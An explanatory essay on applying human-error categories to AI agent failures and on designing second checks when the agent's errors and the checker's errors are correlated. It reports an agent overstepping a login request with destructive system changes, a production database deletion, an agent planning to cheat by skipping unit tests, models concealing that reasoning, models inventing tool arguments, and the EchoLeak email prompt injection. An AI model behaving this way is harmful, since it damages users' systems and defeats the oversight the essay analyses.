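# Human error categories and AI agent mistakes: designing a second check when errors are not independent

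## Slips, lapses, mistakes and the reasoning behind a second check

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model produces only text, but the surrounding software treats some of that text as commands. This lets the model search a database, edit a file or pay an invoice, then read the result and choose the next step. A bad choice therefore has real effects, such as money leaving an account. The usual precaution is to have one party act and another check, as banks, hospitals and engineering teams have long done with people. An agent's checker may be a person, a rule layer (a fixed program that approves or blocks actions by written rules, without using a language model) or a model judge (a language model that approves or blocks proposed actions, or grades another model's work).

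The value of a second check depends on the errors that reach it. Much of the vocabulary for describing errors comes from psychologists who studied people, especially James Reason, whose book *Human Error* appeared in 1990. Reason wrote about nurses, pilots and reactor operators, and whether his remedies work on software is a separate question. His categories are still a good place to start, because they distinguish failures that look the same from outside.

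### Four categories of error

Reason sorted errors by what the person intended, using a procedure that appears in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his later book *The Human Contribution*. The first question is whether the person meant to act at all. If not, the event was an involuntary movement and doesn't count as an error. The next question is whether the action went as planned. If it didn't, the fault lies in execution or memory. If it did and the result was still wrong, the plan itself was probably at fault.

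A slip is an error of execution, in which the plan is right but the person does something they didn't intend, such as switching on the kettle when they want toast. A lapse is an error of memory, in which the person forgets an intended step or a known instruction, as when they forget to post a letter. A mistake is an error of planning. A driver who takes the motorway to save time on a holiday Friday, when it is jammed, makes every turn he intended, but the plan is wrong. The 1990 book's wording, which the online summary *Human Error Types* reproduces, covers faulty judgement in choosing the aim as well as the means.

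In this scheme, "mistake" keeps its narrow sense and "error" is the general word. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule the actor knows, such as driving at 50 in a 30 zone because you are late. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, treated errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation. The distinction is not sharp, since someone who skips a standard procedure may have misunderstood it, ignored it, or both.

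Researchers dispute how much labels like "slip" and "mistake" explain, but the label affects what to do next. Suppose a patient gets the wrong dose of a drug. Perhaps the doctor meant to write 0.5 milligrams and wrote 5, which is a slip. Or perhaps the doctor applied the wrong formula for a patient with kidney disease, or had never learned that kidney disease calls for a lower dose. Both of those are mistakes. A clearer prescription form might prevent the slip, but it wouldn't help a doctor who didn't know to lower the dose.

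Donald Norman, an American psychologist, had already explained how slips happen in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), which drew on roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In his account, a practised action starts with a broad intention, such as driving home, which activates a set of smaller routines. Each routine runs without further thought when its conditions are met. His example is a trip to the fish store along almost the same route as the drive home. The detour needs its own routine, which has to be active at one particular junction. If it is too weak at that moment, the familiar routine continues and the driver arrives home without fish. Norman called it a capture error when a frequent routine takes over from a rarer one. He used "slip" more broadly than Reason did, including forgotten intentions and skipped steps, which Reason would call lapses. He left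 out errors in setting goals and making decisions.

Reason took another piece of his scheme from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer. As Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts, Rasmussen worked at an atomic energy laboratory, where he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols*, separated three levels of performance, for which De Montfort University's *Types of Error* gives short definitions:

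- Skill-based performance is highly practised and nearly automatic, like changing gear.
- Rule-based performance means recognising a situation and applying a stored rule to it. The oil light comes on, so the driver pulls over.
- Knowledge-based performance is what remains when no stored rule fits. A flood has closed the road in an unfamiliar town, and the driver has to reason out another way home.

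Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes occur at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. For example, a doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic, diagnoses flu and misses the meningitis has made a rule-based mistake, because the doctor applied a normally good rule to an exception.

The Flight Safety Foundation cites Reason as saying that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and lapses, partly because people can disagree about what the right plan would have been. For anyone designing a check, this is the most useful consequence of the distinction. A checker who has the plan can detect a slip by comparing the action with it, but this comparison won't reveal a mistake, because the action matches the plan.

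### The Swiss-cheese model

In a hospital or a power station, an error rarely does harm by itself because there are defences against it, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown or a pharmacist who reads the prescription. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, published in the *British Medical Journal*, pictured these defences as a row of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but a hazard that gets through one slice is normally stopped by the next. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. The holes move, open and close as conditions change. The idea goes back to Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, though Flight Safety Australia notes that the Swiss cheese name caught on later.

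The holes have two sources. Active failures are slips, lapses, mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effect is immediate and usually brief. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, come from people further away, such as designers, managers and those who write procedures, and can lie dormant for years.

Most accidents combine active and latent failures. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. The open doors were an active failure. The latent failures were an overworked, short-handed crew and pressure from management to keep to the schedule at Dover. Reason's 1990 paper also cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which analysed 180 reports of significant events and found 387 root causes. Reason estimated that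 operators initiated only about 8% of these causes and that most began in maintenance or management decisions.

### Maker-checker control and the multiplication argument

Payments departments routinely use a second check called maker-checker control, which requires one party to prepare an action and a different party to approve it. Typically, a clerk (the maker) enters the payee, account number and amount from an invoice, and the system holds the payment. A colleague with a separate login (the checker) compares the entry with the invoice, then releases or rejects the payment. The software blocks the login that made the entry from releasing it. Maker-checker control applies separation of duties, the principle that no single person should control every step of a transaction. Under the same principle, a firm may bar the employee who adds new suppliers from paying them.

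A second check guards against both theft and error. It makes theft harder because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. Its value against honest error depends on the probability that the checker will catch the mistake.

Suppose two checks each examine every payment before it goes out, and each, working alone, lets through 10% of the wrong ones. That 10% is the solo miss rate. The joint miss rate is the share of wrong payments that both checks let through:

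joint miss rate = (first check's solo miss rate) × (second check's miss rate on the cases the first check missed)

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, the second check will also miss 10% of the errors that the first missed. Together they let through 1% of errors (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01).

The whole gain depends on that "if". Take 1,000 wrong payments. The first check misses 100 of them and the second check also misses 100, but these need not be a random draw:

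| Of the 100 that the first check missed, the second check misses | Wrong payments that go out | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0% |
| 10 (independence) | 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 5% |
| all 100 | 100 | 10% |

Each check's solo miss rate is the same in every row, and only the overlap changes. In the last row, the second check costs money but catches nothing that the first missed. Misses are correlated, whatever the cause, when they coincide more often than multiplying the two solo rates predicts. Even accurate solo rates can't show which row applies.

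The same problem can affect a single maker and a single checker. A checker who finds 90% of the errors an auditor plants in a test may find far fewer of the errors this maker tends to make. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* lists conditions under which inspectors overlook a defect, such as being tired or hurried, not expecting a problem in that place, or having spotted another defect right beside it. At the end of a busy month, the maker and checker can easily both be tired and hurried when they handle the same invoice.

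### Reason did not think human error was random

Reason wrote in 2000 that mishaps, "far from being random", fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is involved. His chapter on the varieties of error lists the belief in random error among the myths of the subject. His work therefore doesn't support the first half of the argument that a second person helps because human error is random, while a second machine doesn't because machine error is systematic.

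His best evidence comes from British studies of trains that passed a red signal, which found that a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases. If driver carelessness were the cause, the errors would have been spread across the network. The clustering suggests that these signals were hard to see or badly placed, so different drivers kept misreading them. This makes a second check less useful, because a second driver looking at the same signal is likely to misread it too.

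Slips also follow a pattern. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit, as when Norman went home without his fish. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. Reason's general explanation is that when attention, memory or knowledge leaves an action incompletely specified, the mind fills the gap with whatever is frequent and familiar in that setting. This default is usually right, but when it is wrong, it errs predictably toward the familiar.

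An older distinction makes this more exact. Schmidt, Lee and colleagues, in *Using constant error and variable error*, reprint a comparison that Alphonse Chapanis, a pioneer of human-factors research, made in 1951 between the targets of two riflemen. Rifleman A's shots scatter widely around the centre. Rifleman B's shots land close together, well off to one side. Constant error is the average distance from the target, with its direction (left or right), and it measures bias. Variable error is the spread of the shots around their own average. The two combine into overall error:

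mean squared error = (constant error)² + (variable error)²

In an invented example, shooter A's three shots land 10 cm left of centre, at the centre and 10 cm right, while shooter B's land 9, 10 and 11 cm to the right. A has a constant error of 0 and a variable error of about 8.2 cm. B has a constant error of 10 cm and a variable error of about 0.8 cm. A's overall error (root mean square) is 8.2 cm, which is smaller than B's 10.0 cm. Chapanis still called B much the better shot, because a single adjustment of the sights removes B's constant error and leaves only the 0.8 cm variable error, while no adjustment will bring A's shots closer together.

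Chapanis's verdict assumes that somebody looks at the target. Until then, B keeps missing, and the tight group of shots gives a false impression of skill. The same holds for an agent. A repeatable error, measured statistically as bias, recurs when the same agent gets the same task again. A variable error, measured as variance, appears in only some runs of a task. Repeatable errors may be easier to fix once someone has found them, but consistent results alone won't reveal them.

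Reason also did not assume that layers of defence fail independently. On his account, a single latent condition can both provoke an error and open lasting holes in the defences that should have caught it. Understaffing, for example, can rush both the clerk who does the work and the person who checks it. Similarly, he argued in his 1990 paper that one deficiency in training can show up as many unsafe acts that look unrelated.

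Reason (1998) argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that well-defended systems seldom fail all at once, because their layers differ from one another and sit in different parts of the organisation. He thought only the organisation's culture was widespread enough to weaken every layer. In one of his examples, managers in London noticed shortly before Barings Bank collapsed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings, but they didn't resolve the problem because something else always seemed more pressing. Reason's confidence in layers therefore depended on real differences between them, and two checkers who read the same screen under the same instructions may have very few.

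### Two questions inside the word "systematic"

People who call an agent's errors "systematic" may mean that the agent makes the same error every time, or that the checker makes it too. The riflemen show why these are separate claims. Suppose B has a partner. If only B's sights are off, his error repeats but his partner doesn't share it. If the same armourer set both rifles wrongly, the error repeats and both men share it. If the sights are good but the wind is gusty, a gust may push both men's shots to the left on one round and be gone by the next, so the error is shared but doesn't repeat consistently. If each man flinches now and then, independently of the other, the error is neither repeatable nor shared.

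An agent may repeat its error when it gets the same task again, and the checker may miss the error too. Running the agent ten times on one task helps test for the first problem but not the second. Testing for the second requires showing the checker the agent's wrong actions and counting how many it approves. The checker can miss the agent's error without having the same internal fault. For example, a checker that never looks at the account number will pass every wrong account number, whatever went wrong in the agent.

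The table gives an invented example of each combination, all from an agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

| | The checker tends to miss the error too | The checker tends to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats the error | A Canadian supplier's invoice shows a dollar sign and no currency. The agent pays in US dollars on every run, and a model judge that reads the same invoice approves every time. | The agent's instructions contain a supplier's old account number, and the agent pays that account on every run. A rule layer compares the number with the current supplier register and blocks the payment. |
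| The error appears in some runs only | Two suppliers have nearly identical names, and in one run out of twenty the agent picks the wrong one. The model judge sees a plausible name and usually approves. | In one run out of twenty the agent drops a digit from the amount. A rule layer compares the amount with the purchase order and blocks the payment. |

The Canadian invoice is the most worrying case. Rerunning the agent produces the same payment and asking the judge again produces the same approval, so the agreement looks reassuring. The old account number error is just as repeatable, but the rule layer blocks the payment because it checks a register that doesn't depend on the agent's instructions.

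## How to classify an agent's failure from its record

Reason's categories depend on what the person meant to do. An investigator can ask a nurse about that, but for an agent the main evidence is the log of the model's inputs and outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a full log should contain: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the web pages and tool results the model received, its reasoning, and its actions. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that many models write before they act.

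The log should also cover the scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input and turns its output into tool calls. A coding agent may leave a bug unfixed because the scaffolding passed on only part of the error message. Without the scaffolding's log, this failure looks the same as one where the agent received the whole message and ignored it.

AI providers may also delete logs or never store them. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Anyone who wants to classify failures should keep their own copies.

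### The steps

With the log in hand, the classification goes like this:

1. Start from the harm and work back to the earliest wrong step that the agent never put right.
2. Check that the fault at that step lies with the agent. If it sent a valid request to a service that was down, record a tool failure and stop.
3. Write down what the user and the system prompt had asked for, including any limits.
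4. Write down the plan the agent stated just before the wrong step.
5. Decide whether that plan, carried out exactly, would have done what the user asked and stayed within the limits.
6. If it would have, compare the plan with the action. A different action is a slip, and a missing one is a lapse.
7. If it wouldn't have, look for an instruction that the agent had already received and that the plan breaks. If the reasoning no longer mentions the instruction, the failure is a lapse. If the reasoning mentions it and sets it aside, it is a violation. If the agent misread the instruction, or never had one, it is a mistake.

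The first wrong step can be hard to find. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) splits each task into subtasks and takes the first one that failed. For example, "Change my flight tomorrow to the cheapest option" becomes four subtasks: look up the customer, find the booking, find the cheapest alternative and change the booking. It then splits the last subtask again, because an agent can wrongly judge that the airline's rules allow a change, or judge correctly but enter the change wrongly. It ignores errors that the agent corrected without affecting the result, such as a mistyped command that it retyped.

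*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) uses a similar rule. Its annotators assigned each failure to the stage where the fault entered if the evidence showed it, and otherwise to the earliest visible sign. If an agent misunderstands the goal at the start and only the final answer looks wrong, the failure still belongs to the start.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "decisive" error rather than the earliest one, meaning the failure whose later effects best explain the bad result. It does so because capable agents often recover from early errors, so the first anomaly in a log may be harmless. Skipping the errors that the agent corrected removes most of the disagreement between the two approaches. The remaining disagreement matters for designing a check, because after an early error the later actions can all look correct. In one of the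 benchmarks that Song and colleagues studied, a medical agent asked for a patient's records, and the tool returned only some of them by default. The agent treated these as the full history. A checker that saw only the same partial records and the agent's final order would have no reason to object.

The third step, writing down what the user asked for, can settle a case by itself. Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 incident in which Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to log in to another computer on his network. The agent then made system changes that left the computer unusable. The request covered only the login, so the search for the wrong step should begin at the first change to the system, even if that change looked like sensible maintenance.

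### What each category looks like in an agent

| Category | Typical agent failure | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A wrong argument in a tool call | The stated plan has the right value or tool, and the call has a different one |
| Lapse | An instruction lost from a long context | The instruction appears in an earlier input, but later reasoning and actions leave it out |
| Rule-based mistake | A familiar fix misapplied | The plan is a standard response to the symptom, but earlier tool results showed that this case was different |
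| Knowledge-based mistake | A false belief about the environment | The plan rests on a claim about files, accounts or permissions that the agent never checked |
| Violation | A stated rule broken | The reasoning mentions the rule and the agent goes ahead anyway |

Here "context" means all the text the model receives at a given step, which in a long task can include hours of earlier work.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) annotates the logs of agents that did web research and repaired software, and these logs contain good examples of several of these errors. One agent wrote that it would now call its search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task on the screen. This is a slip, because the plan was fine but the action didn't match it. Another agent printed a long output in full although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters, which looks like a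 lapse. A third concluded, without checking, that a variable didn't hold the file paths it had expected. Any plan based on that unsupported belief about the environment would be a mistake.

A wrong argument in a tool call can be a planning error rather than a slip. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a test in which users left out a value that the tool required. Models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one. The agent never had the right value, so the error lies in its plan to go ahead without it.

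Lapses need a similar check, which is whether the instruction was still in the context when the error occurred. If the scaffolding cut it while shortening the context, the fault lies in the scaffolding. If it was still there, the model failed to use it, which seems to be common in long tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task was placed inside a longer history, even though the relevant information was still in the context. In the logs, agents lost track of the objective and repeated themselves.

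Repeating a failed step with only the information it needs can help to separate a slip or lapse from a mistake. Song and colleagues were surprised to find agents failing at simple comparisons and averages, but the model consistently got the answer right when they gave it the same operation with only the necessary figures. It could also apply the airline's rules in isolation but not in the middle of a crowded task. They attribute these failures to distraction by the rest of the context. Whatever the mechanism, an agent that passes this test has the necessary knowledge, so its original failure is less likely to be a mistake in Reason's sense. An agent that still fails probably lacks the knowledge or is misapplying it.

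"Violation" is the label people are most likely to overuse. Song and colleagues' category "domain rule violation" covers an agent that changes a booking the airline's rules protect, and also one that tells a customer an allowed upgrade is forbidden. Neither requires any sign that the agent knew the rule and chose to break it, so most of these failures would count as lapses or mistakes in Reason's scheme. An OpenAI evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite provides better evidence of a violation, because the agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works).

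### The PocketOS deletion

In 2026 an agent running in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. A production database is the live one that a business runs on, as opposed to a test copy. The deletion is a useful exercise because the outcome alone is compatible with every category:

- It was a slip if the agent's stated plan was to delete a test database and the command named the production one.
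- It was a lapse if the agent had received an instruction to leave production data alone and its reasoning had stopped mentioning it.
- It was a mistake if the agent meant to delete that database because it wrongly took it for a disposable copy, or because deleting and rebuilding is a familiar fix for the fault it was working on.
- It was a violation if the reasoning mentioned a rule against destructive commands and the agent ran one regardless.

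To choose between these, an investigator needs the instructions in the agent's context when it issued the command, the reasoning just before the command, and the command itself. An explanation the agent writes afterwards is much weaker evidence, because the damage is already part of its input and a model can fluently admit to breaking a rule whether or not the rule played any part in its reasoning at the time.

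The agent had access that let it delete the database. Unless the task required the power to delete live data, that access belongs in the report, whether the deletion was a slip or a violation. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the contextual factors that lead to incidents, and Reason would have called it a latent condition. If the deletion is the only evidence, the defensible entry is "wrong action, category undetermined", with the access recorded separately.

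Ezell and colleagues had a similar difficulty classifying EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Two contributing factors are fairly clear from public information. The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious input or the harmful output, and Copilot had access to an inbox that an attacker could write to. The model's error is less clear. The model may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's request, which would be a mistake, or it may have identified them and complied anyway, which would be closer to a violation. Public advisories left out the intermediate prompts and reasoning that could show which it was.

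### Schemes built for agents

Several research groups have built categories for agents directly. Ezell and colleagues stay closest to the study of human error. They divide an agent's "cognitive errors" into four functions, which they illustrate with a coding assistant that has to add Stripe, a payment service, to a website:

- An observation error is a failure to notice an input. The assistant overlooks an existing piece of the website's code and plans to write a duplicate.
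- An understanding error is a failure to see what an input means for the task. The assistant doesn't realise that a subscription requires repeat billing.
- A decision-making error is a poor choice between courses of action. The assistant builds its own card form when Stripe supplies a safer one.
- An action execution error is a failure to carry out the choice properly. The assistant leaves out the code for handling errors.

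The scheme describes planning failures in more detail than Reason's does, since a bad plan may come from any of the first three functions. It is less helpful for lapses, which it splits across three functions. Inadequate memory capacity comes under observation, forgetting the goal under decision-making, and failing to act at all under action execution. The framework's categories are also purely conceptual, not drawn from a sample of failures.

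The other schemes did come from samples, so it makes sense to ask whether two people applying them would choose the same label. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 80% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

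MAST is probably the best known of these schemes. Mert Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025 for systems of several cooperating agents. It divides fourteen failure modes into three groups. The table compares it with the other schemes.

| Scheme | Sample | Method | Agreement | Commonest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, as Albayaydh and colleagues report it | Seven multi-agent frameworks, over 200 tasks | Manual annotation of logs | Kappa 0.88 | Specification and system design, about 42%; misalignment between agents, about 37% |
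| TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues | 148 logs, 841 errors | Four annotators marked errors step by step | Reviewers changed 5–6% of steps | Formatting errors and failure to follow instructions, 42% together |
| Aegis, by Song and colleagues | 142 failed runs on five benchmarks, three models | First failed subtask, one of six modes | None given with the method | Varies by benchmark |
| Li and colleagues | 1,196 failures from GitHub, 397 from research papers | 65 types, plus stage and capability | Kappa 0.65 for type on GitHub, 0.72 on papers | On GitHub, outside service or tool failures, 26%; tool misuse, 15% |
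| Albayaydh and colleagues | 27 papers, 19 benchmarks | Grouped over sixty named categories into six clusters | None; a narrative review | Not ranked |

The entries in the last column differ almost completely from row to row, and much of the difference comes from the samples. Software developers report failures on GitHub, a site where they share code and log bugs. A broken connection to an outside service leaves an error message that they can paste into a report, but a poor plan often doesn't. Li and colleagues found that planning failures made up 8.1% of the cases they took from research papers but only 0.7% of those from GitHub. They warn that such gaps may reflect what people notice and report, and don't necessarily mean that planning failures are rare in practice.

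The TRAIL figure also needs some care because Deshpande and colleagues added constraints, such as limits on output length, to the software half of the sample to provoke errors, which gave agents more chances to break one. They also rated about 44% of the errors in the group that includes formatting and instruction-following as low impact. Outside services rarely failed in their logs, but the researchers considered such failures potentially catastrophic because an agent often can't recover from them.

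In Aegis, the commonest failure changes with the task. Song and colleagues give counts for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 150 tasks. It failed 53 of them:

| Failure mode | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| Mishandled a tool's output, for example by miscalculating an average | 14 |
| Failed to find all the information it needed | 13 |
| Ran out of turns or text allowance | 12 |
| Didn't follow the user's instruction | 7 |
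| Broke or misapplied a rule of the business | 4 |
| Lost track of where it was, for example in which folder | 3 |

Ten of the 13 failures to find information came from the medical benchmark, and all seven failures to follow instructions came from the file-handling one. An average over these five benchmarks therefore says little about an agent that pays invoices. (The percentages in the paper's text are less reliable than the counts, since those for the retail benchmark add up to more than 100%.)

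The agreement figures aren't directly comparable either. In TRAIL, reviewers checked existing labels, which makes agreement easier than labelling from scratch. Only 575 of the 1,987 steps contained an error, so leaving an error-free step alone also counted as agreement. Li and colleagues used a stricter check, in which a second annotator labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 cases from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 depending on the question. Annotators agreed least about the type of failure in the GitHub cases and about the stage at which the failure arose in the cases from papers.

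In their pilot, before they refined the definitions and wrote rules for borderline cases, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. This is perhaps the most useful result for a team starting its own classification. Two people who label an agent's failures using only a list of categories should expect to disagree often, and should agree on how to label some shared examples before they count anything.

Albayaydh and colleagues point out that several independent groups had drawn distinctions similar to their six clusters, which range from tool calls and planning to safety and the validity of benchmarks. This agreement is weaker evidence for the clusters than it seems, because they built the clusters from those groups' categories. One of the six, the validity of measurement, concerns faulty benchmarks rather than agent errors.

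A model that could do the labelling would save a lot of time. Annotating one TRAIL log took 30 to 40 minutes, and nearly two hours with verification. The best of the eight models Deshpande and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the category and the location of errors right only 11% of the time. Bi and colleagues report 18% for GPT-5.1 when it worked unaided on their failure datasets. Their own system converts the log into a structured graph and then tests for one failure mode at a time. It located 28% to 54% of the failures in a dataset they made by inserting errors into successful runs. Newer models may well do better than these 2025 ones, but a team should check a model's labels against the team's own before relying on them.

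### Where the human categories fit badly

The whole procedure relies on the agent's stated plan, which may not be what produced the action. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its output. They also cite an experiment showing that penalising a model in training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A log with no mention of a rule therefore doesn't prove that the agent had forgotten the rule. An apparent lapse could be a violation that the model has learned not to write down.

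Slips have the same weakness. When the plan and the action differ, a person has usually done something they didn't intend. With an agent, another possibility is that the plan never controlled the action. The log alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Treating the labels as descriptions of observable flaws avoids most of the trouble. Ezell and colleagues do this and make no claim that an agent has human-like mental states. Bi and colleagues do something similar with a failure mode called "action mismatch". A model judge checks whether the stated purpose of one step fits the tool call in the next, so nobody has to know what the agent intended. In an incident report, "the action departed from the stated plan" is safer than "the agent got distracted", and it still gives the designer of a check something to look for.

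Some failures fit several labels. The agent that printed its task when it had planned to call a search agent committed a slip in Reason's terms. Deshpande and colleagues filed it under "tool selection error", and under the scheme of Bi and colleagues it would be an action mismatch. All three labels are reasonable. A single run can also contain many separate errors, and the TRAIL logs averaged 5.7 each. Li and colleagues dealt with this by breaking each report into single failures and giving each failure one primary stage and one primary capability, without ruling out other contributors. This counts each failure only once, but it hides which labels occur together. A team can record the secondary labels in a separate column and leave them out of the totals.

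The largest gap is that many failures don't start in the agent. Li and colleagues attributed 47.5% of their GitHub cases to outside conditions such as a changed interface or a service that was down, 51.7% to the agent, and under 1% to both. They use a failed tool call to show how similar these cases can look. If the agent invented an argument, the agent is at fault. If the request was valid but the service was unavailable, the cause is outside the agent. If the service returned garbled data and the agent didn't check it, both contributed. Because these cases reflect what people report on GitHub, the 47.5% shouldn't be read as the share for agents in general, but it is a good reason to check for a tool failure early in the procedure.

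Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined this surrounding machinery in more detail. They sorted 385 faults from 40 software projects into 34 types. The leading root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in software that the project depended on (21.9%). In one recurring pattern, a login credential expired and the code that should have renewed it didn't work properly, so the agent's requests failed. Asking what the agent intended doesn't help classify a fault like this, because the cause may be a slip that a programmer made months earlier, which is a latent condition for the agent. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had met, though some wanted more on coordination between agents.

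MAST is strongest on coordination failures. Li and colleagues compared their 65 types with its fourteen modes and found that MAST has finer categories for failures between agents that work together, but 63% of their GitHub cases fell into types with no MAST counterpart. The 63% is approximate, because when they inspected 50 cases individually, the result matched this type-by-type mapping in only 36. Both schemes are for agents, so the comparison doesn't measure how well human error categories fit.

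Reason's scheme is hard to apply to failures between agents because each agent may have done exactly what it planned. Suppose one agent reads invoices and passes on the amount before tax, and a second agent pays that amount, assuming it includes tax. The supplier is underpaid. Both agents acted as planned, and each plan was reasonable given what that agent had in its context. The error is in the handover, and an investigator will find it only by reading the message between them.

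## Whether the remedies for human error work on agents

A label such as "slip" or "lapse" is useful if it points to a cause that someone can fix. For people it often does, since a tired nurse can rest and an untrained one can take a course. An agent can order the wrong dose without being tired, and it cannot take a course. The table compares the usual human causes and remedies with the likely causes in an agent. The agent column is partly inference, because a log rarely proves why a model produced a particular output.

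| Category | Usual human cause | Usual human remedy | Likely cause in an agent | Does the remedy carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Attention drifts or tires, and a habit takes over | Rest, rotation, forms that reject bad entries | A crowded context, or a familiar value that displaces the right one | Rest and rotation don't, though a shorter context can help. Forms that reject bad entries do. |
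| Lapse | Interruption, or too much to remember | Checklists and reminders | The scaffolding cut the instruction, or the model failed to use it | A written reminder helps somewhat. A program that blocks the next step until the earlier one is complete is safer. |
| Mistake | A good rule applied to an exception, or missing knowledge | Training, a second opinion | A common pattern from the training data, or a fact the agent never received | Supplying the fact does. Users can rarely retrain the model, and a second opinion may go wrong in the same way. |
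| Violation | Haste, or a belief that the rule is pointless | Supervision, discipline, better rules | Training that rewarded finishing the task, or conflicting instructions | Discipline doesn't. Clearer rules can help, and removing the permission does. |

Remedies that change how the work is done mostly carry over to agents, but few that change the worker's condition do. Surgical teams count their instruments before closing a wound, and the count reveals a missing clamp whether the surgeon was tired, distracted or badly taught. Comparing the number of invoices an agent received with the number of payments it prepared likewise reveals a missing payment, whatever the cause.

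### Rest, rotation, checklists, training and fresh eyes

Language models don't get tired, but their context fills up during a long task. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes models that write shorter reasoning about the same problem when irrelevant material surrounds it. Prompting them for maximum effort, much like telling a worker to take more care, had little effect. The prompt lengthened the reasoning by 10–15% when there was no irrelevant material, and it wasn't enough to offset the shortening when there was.

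For an agent, the closest thing to rest is a new session that contains only what the next step needs. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that a model could do a calculation correctly in isolation after failing at it in a crowded task. But a new session also loses any instruction that nobody copied into it, so a careless restart can cause a lapse even if it fixes a slip.

Rotation helps even less with agents. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make errors when they do one task for too long (Schneier and Sanders, 2025, *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*). Replacing one copy of a model with another changes only the context. Replacing it with a different model might change the errors, but that has to be measured.

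A checklist can be text that the agent reads or a gate that software enforces. The text version relies on the model to follow it. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers gave reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, the full procedure for solving a puzzle. The models still failed at about the same point as they had without it. Critics blamed some of the failures on output length limits, so the paper is weak evidence about checklists in general. The enforced version doesn't rely on the model to follow it. For example, payment software can block any payment that lacks a matching purchase order, whether or not the agent remembered to look for one.

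Training is the remedy that differs most between people and agents. A clerk who learns that one supplier invoices in Canadian dollars will probably remember it next month. An agent will retain this only if someone adds it to the instructions, a saved memory or a database that the agent uses. The developer can change the model itself, but most customers can't. However, a correction to shared instructions reaches every copy of the agent at once, whereas a hospital has to teach each nurse. Someone should then test the agent on a few more cases to see whether the correction worked.

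The last remedy is to have a colleague review the work, because a person who has just written a report tends to read what they meant to write. Models have a similar weakness. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model became more confident in its answer when that answer was visible in the context. A new session can remove the first agent's reasoning, but a reviewer normally has to see the finished work, which can mislead the reviewer even without that reasoning.

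In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked separate sessions of a model to estimate the chance of success on coding tasks, before and after another session had written the code. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any attempt, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. A session that reviewed the finished code called the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

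The reviewer's instructions affected its estimate. On another task, a reviewer asked only to judge the code gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the code a 25% chance. That code failed too. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

### The case that model errors are different in kind

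Schneier, who writes on security, and Sanders, a data scientist, argue that the mismatch goes beyond a few remedies, because people have built their defences around recognisable patterns of human error. Human errors cluster at the edge of what someone knows, so one calculus error suggests there will be others. People make more errors when they are tired. They also tend to show their ignorance, and someone who is bad at calculus will often say "I don't know". Model errors, in their account, are spread much more evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It also sounds equally sure when it is right and when it is absurdly wrong.

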